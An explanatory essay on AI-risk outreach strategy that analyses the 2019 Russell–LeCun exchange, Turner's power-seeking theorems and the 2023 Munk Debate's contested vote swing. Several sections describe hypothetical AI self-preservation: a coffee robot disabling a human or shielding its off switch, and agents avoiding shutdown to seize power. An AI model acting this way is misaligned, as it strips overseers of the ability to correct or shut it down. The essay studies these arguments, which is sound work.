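# Whether AI safety outreach should target entrenched skeptics or the researchers who follow them

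## Two ways to spend outreach effort

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they are building could lead to human extinction. Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a category that also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about these risks have tried to persuade their colleagues through debates, essays and private conversations. Outreach here means deliberate effort to get AI researchers to consider, accept or work on the risks of advanced AI. It takes time, so the people doing it have to choose whom to address. They can approach the few famous researchers who publicly reject the worry about extinction, or those researchers' followers, meaning the students, colleagues and readers who take cues from them.

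Much of the technical concern is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. People who worry about this argue that a system with a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous through instrumental convergence. This is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, since both help it achieve that goal. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, makes a similar argument. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a bad actor.

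### The skeptics and their standing

A skeptic here is a researcher who rejects or heavily discounts the claim that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who now has his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

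Andrew Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and the online course provider Coursera. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that he still calls warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science".

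Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has studied AI and human cognition for four decades. At the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate in Canada, she and LeCun argued that AI does not pose an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, as *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recounts.

Others hold views similar to those of these three. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that talk of it does harm once it dominates the discourse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a scholarly alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as electricity and the internet did, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species.

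The skeptics reject different premises. Jordan doubts that superintelligence is a useful idea. LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible and controllable. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post by one of his critics, traces most of the disagreement to LeCun's belief that he knows, in broad outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. An argument that would trouble one of them may therefore have no effect on the other.

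Their views influence other researchers partly because few people have time to study the arguments about extinction, and a record of being right about neural networks seems like a reason to trust someone's judgment about where the technology leads. Senior figures also hire, supervise and set research agendas; while at Meta, LeCun was also a professor at New York University. Ng and Mitchell reach people mainly by explaining things. For example, the writer Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, credits Mitchell's articles and books with helping him form his picture of what language models are. Research from other fields has examined whether working scientists change direction when a leading figure does.

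An entrenched skeptic has defended a view in public so often that reversing it would visibly damage their reputation. Psychologists call a stated position that others know about a "public commitment." LeCun and Ng have both publicly committed to their views many times. In 2023, for instance, they recorded a joint conversation opposing a proposed six-month pause in AI development, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Entrenchment doesn't show whether a skeptic is right or wrong, because a researcher who is right and sees no new evidence will also repeat the same view for years.

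### Three aims

Someone who invites LeCun to a debate might hope to change his mind. Or they might hope that some of his followers will come to take the risk seriously, whatever he does. They might also want to reach onlookers, who watch or read the exchange without taking part, whether or not they follow either side. The hope for onlookers can be modest. A student might still think the risk is small but come to see the question as open to serious argument rather than silly.

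Writers on outreach often conflate persuading entrenched skeptics with persuading the researchers who follow them, but the tactics conflict. A skeptic is more likely to concede a point in private, over many hours, to someone who concedes points in return, but the skeptic's followers never see that conversation. A sharp rebuttal on stage may impress them while giving the skeptic one more public commitment to defend.

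The measure of success also depends on the audience. Outreach to a skeptic is judged by what he says a year later or, better, what he does. Outreach to his followers is judged by what they choose to work on. For onlookers, the measure is usually a poll, which records little more than their opinion on the night of the debate. A debate may therefore achieve what its organizers wanted even if the skeptic doesn't change his mind. Persuading the audience may also have no effect on the research done in any laboratory.

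### The case for the famous

The forum post *Reshaping the AI Industry* argues for trying to persuade the most influential people. Its premise is that influence over the field is concentrated. The best researchers are, in the author's estimate, orders of magnitude more productive than the median, a few corporations pay for most of the progress, and a few companies and states control most of the computing power. Slowing or redirecting the field would then require the agreement of very few people. The post even describes a hypothetical project devoted to finding the arguments that would convince one particular person.

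The author's second premise is that if the leading researchers change their minds, their views will "quickly trickle down to the rest of the field". One plausible mechanism is that doctoral students who privately worry about extinction have reason to keep quiet if the most admired person in the subject calls the idea preposterous. Once that person says the worry is reasonable, students can raise it with a supervisor or put it in a grant application with much less risk. The post gives no evidence for this expectation, though.

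The author also sees two difficulties. One is that famous AI researchers can lose their fame. Most leaders of the older, symbolic approach, which relied on hand-written rules, lost their position when machine learning took over, and the same may happen to today's leaders. This doesn't worry the author much, since the views should have spread by then, but that answer again depends on the trickle-down.

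The other difficulty seems to me the more serious one for any plan aimed at experts.

Leading researchers have almost certainly heard about AI risk already and dismissed it. The post, summarizing research on public opinion, reports that persuasion, meaning giving people new beliefs, works badly on those who know a subject well. A failed attempt also makes the next one harder, because the listener now knows the argument and has an answer ready. Framing, which changes how much weight people give to their existing beliefs, works better on specialists. In a forum comment, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes warns that a researcher who has been accused of hastening the apocalypse will dismiss later, better approaches as something they have already heard and found stupid. He recommends good teaching and gentle, good-faith argument.

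### The case for the followers

The same post also contains much of the case for reaching many researchers. Its author cites an estimate, with some doubt, that one hour of research in 50, or 2%, goes to safety. If every AI researcher gave 2% of their time to alignment, that alone would double the hours. This might not double the progress, as the author admits, but no single convert, however eminent, could add that many hours.

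Followers are also freer to change their views and research direction. Few have taken a public position on extinction, so they risk little by changing their minds, and the younger ones have yet to pick a research topic. *Reshaping the AI Industry* suggests also appealing to ordinary motives: a less crowded field, decent pay, and problems that don't need vast computing power. The author doubts this would work on top-tier researchers but thinks it might draw in people entering the field, "potentially en masse". These newcomers will also do much of the next decade's research.

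*Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* adds a reason to keep trying. It draws on conversations with about 100 people who worried about AI early and were dismissed or ridiculed, many of whom concluded that mainstream institutions would never listen. The post treats that conclusion as an example of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing someone's behaviour to fixed character when circumstances explain it. It advises civilly repeating what one said five or ten years ago, because someone new may take an interest. This favours outreach to followers, since people who have not yet heard the argument keep joining them. It also counts against giving up on a skeptic permanently, because a skeptic's circumstances change too.

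Logan Riggs, who has worked on plans for approaching AI researchers, sees no need to choose between the two groups. Riggs holds that the top few matter and that the "bottom 10,000's" matter too, for building a movement. Some object that the safety field could not absorb so many newcomers, and Riggs answers that its training programmes should grow. But preparing for LeCun takes time away from graduate students, so somebody has to decide how to divide that time. The forum posts, all by people who already share the worry, offer little basis for that decision beyond experience and intuition.

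### A break-even comparison

A little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a certain number of hours gives a probability *p* of persuading a skeptic who has *N* followers, and that if the skeptic changes position a fraction *f* of them move too. The expected number of followers moved is *p* × *f* × *N*. Suppose the same hours would instead buy *k* conversations with individual researchers, each with a chance *q* of moving someone. That gives *k* × *q*. The skeptic is the better target when

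*p* × *f* × *N* > *k* × *q*, or equivalently *p* > (*k* × *q*) / (*f* × *N*).

The values below are invented, purely to show how the comparison works.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance of persuading the skeptic | the unknown | direct exchanges with skeptics; famous researchers who changed their minds |
| *N* | number of followers | 2,000 | the reach of a leading figure within a field |
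| *f* | share of followers who move if the skeptic does | 5% | studies of scientists' response to their field's leaders; the researchers around LeCun |
| *k* | conversations the same hours buy | 60 | interviews with researchers who are not famous |
| *q* | chance that one conversation moves someone | 10% | the same interviews |

With these figures, a converted skeptic brings along 100 people, and the 60 conversations change six people's minds. The skeptic is the better target only if *p*, the chance of converting them, exceeds 6%.

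That threshold seems low, but it is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 1% of followers move, the converted skeptic brings 20 people and *p* must exceed 30%. At 0.3% he brings six, and even certain success in converting him would only match the conversations. If *f* holds but the conversations work half as often as supposed, the threshold drops to 3%. The case for targeting famous skeptics therefore depends as much on *f* as on *p*, and the forum posts take *f* for granted.

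The formula leaves out the skeptic's own value as a convert. Someone who directs a laboratory's budget may be worth many ordinary researchers. If he is worth 100 of them, again an invented figure, the threshold falls from 6% to 3%. The formula also treats *p* as a single number, but a famous researcher who has never taken a public position is presumably easier to persuade than an equally famous entrenched skeptic. Bengio and Hinton came to worry about extinction, but their example is a guide to LeCun only to the extent that their earlier commitments resembled his.

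Direct evidence on entrenched skeptics comes from a 2019 written exchange between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and from an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which skeptics and worried forecasters tried to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would settle the matter. Experiments on public commitment bear on how much privacy helps.

For a public exchange, the comparison needs a third term, *o*, for the net number of onlookers the exchange moves toward taking the risk seriously. The skeptic is the better target when *p* × *f* × *N* + *o* > *k* × *q*. To avoid counting anyone twice, *o* covers people who move because of the exchange itself, and *f* covers those who move because the skeptic later does. Unlike the other terms, *o* can be negative. If 1,000 researchers watch and a net 1% of them move to the skeptic's side, *o* is −10 and the threshold for *p*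 rises from 6% to 16%. If the same 1% move the other way, the exchange beats the conversations even when the skeptic has no chance of changing his mind.

Most people in real audiences will never do AI research, so each onlooker should probably count for less than one researcher. Whether *o* is positive or negative still matters. The usual evidence is the swing, the change in an audience's vote between the start and end of a debate. One such measurement comes from the Munk Debate, where 67% of the audience began on the worried side.

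### If the skeptics are right

All of this counts it as a gain when a researcher comes to share the worry. The skeptics would object that this presumes the people doing the outreach are right. Ng thinks the industry stokes fear of catastrophe to win publicity and shape regulation, and he told the Senate forum that large companies want rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. If he is right, persuading more researchers does harm, and more effective outreach does more harm per hour. The two sides also give very different estimates of the risk. *Munk AI debate* puts the chance of AI causing extinction within 50 years above 10%, which is at least a million times Ng's figure for a whole century.

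One reply is that engagement can also correct the people doing the outreach. Byrnes grants that some reasonable people have heard and engaged with all the arguments and still put the probability of doom below 10%. Talking to them is a way to find out what they know. This benefit does not depend on *p*, because an hour with a skeptic who never changes their mind can still expose a bad premise.

One reason to talk to skeptics rather than their followers is that an expert is more likely to spot a faulty step in the argument. If persuasion works best on people who know least about a subject, then persuading first-year students is weak evidence that the argument is sound. But an expert's refusal to agree doesn't prove the argument wrong, because they would have a lot to lose by publicly changing their mind.

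The reply holds only when the people doing outreach could lose the argument. *Reshaping the AI Industry* recommends replacing debate with "double-crux", a method in which two people look for a claim that would change either one's mind if it turned out differently. That leaves both sides open to correction. But the post's stated purpose is to persuade, and someone trying to persuade has a motive to overlook when the skeptic makes a better point.

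## The 2019 exchange between Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun

On 26 September 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook (now Meta), and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among our primate ancestors intelligence helped individuals gain power over others. LeCun and Zador argued that because AI systems never went through natural selection, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They did expect armies to use AI as a weapon and worried about jobs and inequality, and they thought talk of killer robots distracted people from those risks.

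LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued against him in the comments. Bengio and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi joined in. Ben Pace later copied the thread to a forum for alignment researchers, and most of what follows comes from Pace (2019), *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

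A commenter named Elliot Olds raised the main objection, which was that an AI told to make money in the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from making money. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point. This is the instrumental convergence argument, and it doesn't depend on the inborn drive that LeCun and Zador had argued against.

### The coffee robot

Russell restated the objection as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decision-making. An MDP specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected reward.

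In Russell's Markov decision process, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button", even though it has no hatred or survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

For example, suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1, the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off first, and disabling the human carries no penalty. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human, so disabling is optimal. A smaller chance of being switched off narrows the gap, but disabling remains optimal as long as that chance is above zero.

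Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved unexpectedly.
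- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

A safeguard can be as simple as a penalty in the objective. If the objective subtracts 0.02 for disabling the human, pressing the button yields 0.98, while leaving the human alone still yields 0.99. Any penalty above 0.01 reverses Russell's result. Zador made the related point that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. A 5% chance that retaliation stops the robot would also deter it.

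More generally, let *V* be the value of the task, *e* the chance that the human switches the robot off, and *c* the penalty for disabling the human. Disabling the human gives the robot a higher expected value when *V* − *c* > *V* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *c* < *e* × *V*.

| Version of the example | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's, with no penalty | 0.99 | 1 | disable |
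| Penalty of 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | leave alone |
| No penalty, 5% chance that retaliation stops the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 | leave alone |
| Penalty of 0.02, task worth 10 | 9.90 | 9.98 | disable |

Russell replied that LeCun's side was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had said what was optimal in the MDP he defined, and they had changed the MDP. Both men could reasonably think they had won, since Russell had shown that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without any survival instinct, and LeCun had shown that a designer who foresees the problem can remove it. Nothing in the toy example suggests that designers would fail to do so.

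As the last row of the table shows, a penalty that works for a minor task may be too small for an important one. Zador suggested in the thread that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put a forcefield around its off switch. But if the objective penalizes only harm to people, this still yields 1, and people have lost control of the robot. Russell pointed out that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. The designer could add a penalty for blocking the switch, but would then have to anticipate the next loophole. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write down, and that commercial pressure would push companies to deploy systems before they were safe enough.

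### Would anyone build it?

Rossi asked why people would build machines that don't share their values. Russell answered that they do it "all the time", because the usual approach to AI is to give a machine a fixed objective and assume the objective is right. One of his examples was social media software that maximizes clicks.

LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing bad side effects and correcting them. The example partly supports both of them. Capable engineers do choose bad objectives, which weakens LeCun's claim that only the very stupid would. They can also replace those objectives, as long as they notice the harm and still control the system.

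LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be easy to update, and people must update them when problems appear. In his view, they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. This seems a fair statement of their main disagreement. The coffee robot example can't settle it, because how quickly people would notice a bad objective, and whether they could still change it, depend on real systems and institutions.

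Several of LeCun's safeguards are also research topics in alignment, including limited tasks, machines that accept correction, and AI systems that police others. LeCun regarded these as ordinary engineering, but alignment researchers generally regard them as unsolved problems. He also thought it was too early to argue about the details. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that one didn't need to know how a future machine would work to see the danger in giving it a fixed objective.

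### Bengio's mediation

Bengio, who later came to fear extinction himself, mediated. He summarized each side's position and suggested that they differed partly over how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. This moved the discussion away from who had misunderstood whom. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun corrected the part about defensive AI systems, which he compared to a police force with authority only over other machines.

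Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over one another, because they can design a machine's objective. But when LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives, Bengio objected that when researchers train one network to judge another's output, the judging network tends to be biased. He liked Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about their objectives, so that they avoid actions that might do harm. He thought a solution seemed reasonable to hope for but wasn't assured, and that it was not too early to start work.

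In his last comment, he argued that mistakes in laws and incentives did limited, local damage when only "weak humans" held power. More powerful agents can exploit such mistakes more easily and do more damage with them, which leaves less time to react. This directly challenged LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems emerge. Pace's copy of the thread ends there, with no answer from LeCun.

### The cost of conceding

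LeCun's first reply to Russell included a personal grievance. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article, Russell had called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false", adding that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun wrote in the thread that Russell had called him stupid. The passage LeCun quoted doesn't use that word, but it clearly implies it.

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligence and "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out the safeguards. Russell was sarcastic too. Besides the remark about 2 + 2, he said the National Rifle Association would approve of armed robots protecting people from other robots.

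Public insults like these make it harder to concede even a small point. LeCun could have agreed with Russell about the toy robot and then argued that nobody would build one. After the Vanity Fair article, that might have looked like admitting he had needed the lesson. He avoided the embarrassment by saying he had understood all along. His own language also made it harder to change his mind, because if he ever decided that safeguards were difficult, he would have to take back what he had said about the intelligence of anyone who got them wrong. Still, LeCun gave reasons for his position, and he might have given the same ones to a politer opponent.

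### Who moved

None of the main participants said they had changed their mind. LeCun's list of shared beliefs mostly repeated his earlier point about updating objectives. Zador accepted that alignment was important and unsolved but still called killer robots a distraction. Russell and LeCun still disagreed in 2026. In February, Russell was still warning that the AI race could end in human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). LeCun was still unconcerned when he and Bengio had another exchange that year.

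Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University when the thread appeared, judged it in much the same way. He reviewed it as part of the selection of the best posts of 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI. Turner didn't think that "people significantly changed their minds", and he found the discussion confused. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and their beliefs about the machine's objective. LeCun instead cited orangutans' lack of domineering behaviour as evidence that instrumental goals are weak. Turner had a stake in this verdict because his own research offered the formal treatment he found missing, but the thread supports his view that people didn't significantly change their minds.

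This is only weak evidence against a high value of *p*, the chance of persuading an entrenched skeptic. A few public comments made after an insult are a poor test of what a patient private conversation might achieve.

### The second audience

Most of the thread's later readers probably found it through Pace, who reproduced it "for posterity". One reader remarked that they would never have come across it on Facebook. More than 30 later forum posts and comments link to Pace's archive, some as late as January 2023. They include *Reshaping the AI Industry* and a post calling for a public adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Fetch The Coffee!* responds only to the point about Russell's robot.

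Rob Bensinger, who nominated the archive for LessWrong's review, thought it could help two kinds of reader. People who already knew about alignment could learn why the field wasn't converging on safety, and newcomers could use the views of leading researchers to orient themselves. Turner agreed about the first group but thought the archive might confuse newcomers, and he wouldn't have used it to introduce anyone to instrumental convergence.

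At least one reader reported a change of view. They said the thread had helped them understand experts who expect alignment to be easy, and had moved them towards thinking that the danger lies mainly in subtle failures, since people would notice the obvious ones. This brought them partly towards LeCun, who trusted people to notice and correct mistakes. But the reader remained worried, so the change wouldn't show up in a simple count of who thinks the risk is serious.

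The technology site The Next Web also covered the thread, in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), which credited Pace and reprinted the coffee robot example and LeCun's five replies. It ended with the question of how much effort to spend on a theoretical problem that, by many expert estimates, had almost no chance of occurring. Readers influenced by that ending may have moved toward the skeptics. Nobody surveyed either audience before and after, so even the sign of *o*, the net number of onlookers moved toward taking the risk seriously, is unknown.

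### Turner's theorems

Turner had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists. When the argument broke out, he wanted to send the participants a paper, but he hadn't finished it. That paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), cites both the Scientific American article and Pace's archive as examples of the view that fear of power-seeking AI comes from treating machines like people.

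Russell described a single robot, whereas the paper considers many possible objectives. For example, an agent might be able to end up permanently in any one of four situations, one of which is being shut down. The situations have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. That share rises with the number of alternatives to shutdown, reaching 99% when there are 99 of them.

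Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this using symmetries in the environment, without assuming human-like instincts. They also define power, roughly, as the average reward an agent could get from a given position across a range of possible objectives. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A position where the agent can either stay or move to one dead end has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two random rewards. In many environments, the actions that keep more options open are optimal for most objectives.

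The theorems are a better reply to Zador than to LeCun. Zador had said that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy. The theorems show that avoiding shutdown is often the best strategy, which is a weaker claim than one about killing. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves open the question of when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others. LeCun's objection was that designers choose objectives carefully, and a count of all possible objectives can't refute that. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good objective. It also cautions that its results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

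Turner decided not to send the argument to LeCun and others until it had passed peer review. An early submission had received two very positive reviews and one very negative one, which identified real flaws that he then fixed. One intelligent reader had spent hours on the paper without understanding it. Waiting made sense if a flawed first version would have given a skeptic grounds to dismiss later ones. But Turner and colleagues did not publish the paper until 2021, two years after the Facebook thread, when it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It did not persuade LeCun, if it ever reached him.

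The paper did reach other researchers. One alignment researcher told Turner that they had often recommended it at the AI company DeepMind, particularly to specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards. A formal conference paper suited that audience better than the older essays on the subject. The exchange with famous skeptics may therefore have helped outreach to less famous researchers, although Turner had begun the work before the exchange and would probably have published it anyway. It is unknown how many of these researchers changed their minds.

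Turner himself later had doubts about the theorems. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued early on that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and no trained system comes close to it. Turner disagreed at the time but later called this "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful. He also came to think the paper confused the reward used in training with the goal a system ends up pursuing. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but the resulting system need not be trying to maximize reward. A theorem about reward-maximizing policies may therefore have little bearing on the systems that training produces.

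A 2022 sequel dropped the assumption of optimality and covered a wider range of decision-makers. Turner considered it better suited to explaining the concern to machine learning researchers, but he hesitated to publicize it because he thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems, including Turner's, face five challenges. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about technical alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI.

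## The 2023 Munk Debate and its audience

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto over much the same disagreement as in the 2019 Facebook thread. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out. The audience voted twice, whereas nobody had polled the thread's readers. In the Munk Debates series, the side that gains votes between the first poll and the second wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

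The motion in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Each of the four speakers made a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. They then argued for about 40 minutes, with Rudyard Griffiths moderating, and made closing statements.

Tegmark argued that technology does more damage as it becomes more powerful, and that superhuman AI would be the most powerful technology yet. He said malicious people might use it, its goals might not match ours, or competition might push companies and governments to hand decisions over to it. Bengio, who had recently changed his mind about the danger, thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. He warned that machines that aim to preserve themselves could take control from people.

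LeCun expected engineers to make human-level AI safe by gradual improvement. According to Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, he compared this to the decades of work that made turbojets reliable. Mitchell said the extinction scenarios were speculation without scientific support. She thought a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also understand what people meant by their instructions, and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as disinformation.

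Both skeptics had defended these views in public before. Mitchell had argued against Russell on a nearly identical motion in a Munk podcast, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in February 2021 (*Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*).

### The votes

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds depending on what they heard, and 92% said yes, which he thought might be a record for the series.

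The audience voted by phone, but the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for votes by email. The first result shown was 61% for the motion and 39% against, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post by Karl von Wendt, who shares Bengio's worry. The organisers later changed this to 64% and 36%. Their official result is a 3-point swing to the skeptics, which won them the debate even though nearly two-thirds of the votes went to the other side.

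Other accounts, including Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* from the following week, put the skeptics' gain at 4 points. Rounding could explain the difference. If support for the motion fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the shares would round to 67% and 64%, 3 points apart, but the drop of 3.8 points would round to 4. The 61% can't be a rounding difference and was presumably an early count of the emailed votes.

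Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net swing with the share of people who switched. If 13% of the audience moved to the skeptics and 10% moved the other way, the net swing would be 3 points, but 23% of the audience would have changed sides.

It is also possible that nobody changed sides. The number of people who answered the email is unknown, and one attendee expected it to be far smaller than the number who voted at the start. If everyone kept their original opinion, but 50% of the skeptics and 44% of the worried attendees replied, the emailed votes would show 64% for the motion, which matches the official result. Even a random sample of 500 replies would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

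The swing to the skeptics could also have been much larger. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found them almost evenly split, but they may not have been typical of the audience.

A 3-point swing is small for this series. The median is 6 points across the 33 Munk Debates with a published swing, from 2008 to November 2026. The organisers have also had to correct results before. In 2018 they announced that the political strategist Steve Bannon had won over part of the audience, but said the next day there had been no net change.

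### The arithmetic of a lopsided start

Even if the emailed votes represented the audience, the skeptics' gain wouldn't show that they argued better, because they had more people to win over. If each side persuaded 10% of the other's supporters, the worried side would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3. Its share would fall from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%. Robert Wiblin made this point in a forum comment about the debate.

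Other combinations give nearly the same final vote.

| Worried people who switch | Skeptics who switch | Worried share afterwards | Share of audience that changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | none | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 63.6% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 31.5% | 64.0% | 23.8% |

In the last row, Bengio and Tegmark persuade almost a third of the audience members who initially disagreed with them, while LeCun and Mitchell persuade only a fifth of those who disagreed with them, yet the skeptics still win the debate. The published totals fit both this row and the first, in which only the skeptics persuade anyone.

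More generally, let *w* be the share of the audience that starts out worried and *s* the share of each camp that switches sides. The worried share changes by *s* × (1 − 2*w*). If *s* is 10%, the worried share falls by 3.4 percentage points in an audience that starts 67% worried, rises by 6 points in one that starts 20% worried, and stays the same in one that starts evenly divided.

This matters for *o*, the onlooker term in the break-even comparison, because the worried side lost supporters even if both sides were equally persuasive. With that comparison's invented figures, a net loss of 3% among 1,000 researchers would raise the required chance of converting the skeptic from 6% to 36%. If switching works this way, people who worry about AI should prefer to debate before audiences that mostly disagree with them, such as a conference of skeptical engineers rather than the Toronto crowd.

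### Votes at other debates

Intelligence Squared US, a debate series now called Open to Debate, has used a similar system since 2006. Its audiences vote for, against or undecided, and the side with the larger gain wins.

The economist Robin Hanson compiled the results of the first 27 Munk Debates for the Overcoming Bias post *Why Refuse To Debate*. The side that started with less support almost always gained. Hanson guessed that giving a position half the time in a prominent debate makes the two sides seem more equally plausible. He advised people whose view is already popular to avoid debating it, provided their refusal wouldn't become public and count against them.

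Alex Tabarrok considered two other explanations in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). One was equal switching, as in the arithmetic above. He doubted it because, if argument always worked this way, opinion on every question would drift toward an even split, whereas people usually reach a consensus. He thought it more likely that many "undecided" voters were lying and already had a view. That can't explain the Toronto result, since the published figures have no undecided group, but his objection to equal switching still applies. If debates push people toward the middle and opinion outside them doesn't stay there, some of the movement may be temporary.

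Open to Debate's later analysis, *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022), covers a larger set of 119 debates and leaves out undecided voters. The average shift toward the winner was 10.3 points. Audiences moved most on science and technology, where the median shift was 15.3 points, compared with 7.6 for politics. Popular positions tended to lose support, again most clearly on science and technology. The report suggests this is because audiences know least about these subjects and have few party loyalties to guide them. Compared with these audiences, the Toronto audience hardly moved, although 92% said they might change their minds.

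From 2012, the series also recorded how each person's vote changed, which the Munk figures don't show. *Winning a Debate* uses these records for 88 debates. In seven of them, the side arguing for the motion began with at least 60% of the vote, as Bengio and Tegmark did. That side lost six of the seven. This is a very small sample, and sides arguing against a motion showed no such pattern when they started with large majorities.

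The same records include real cases like the one in the last row of the table. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favour of the motion and 25% against. The side in favour persuaded 44% of its opponents, lost 26% of its own supporters, and won more of the undecided voters. Yet it officially lost, because its total fell by 1 point while the other side's rose by 10. Judging by the proportion of opponents persuaded would have reversed this result and those of five other debates.

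These votes seem to respond to what the debaters do. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 debates and found that winners, more than losers, took up words their opponents had introduced during the discussion, usually to challenge the point. A statistical model based on this and similar patterns predicted the winner up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

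In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) asked whether the content of arguments matters as well as the delivery. On 118 debates, a model that used only features of language, such as questions and emotional words, predicted 66% of the winners. Accuracy rose to 74% when the model also estimated which topics were inherently strong for each side. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks they have the better case, but the model learned which topics were "strong" from who won. It therefore measures what persuades an audience, which can include false arguments.

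### A better measurement

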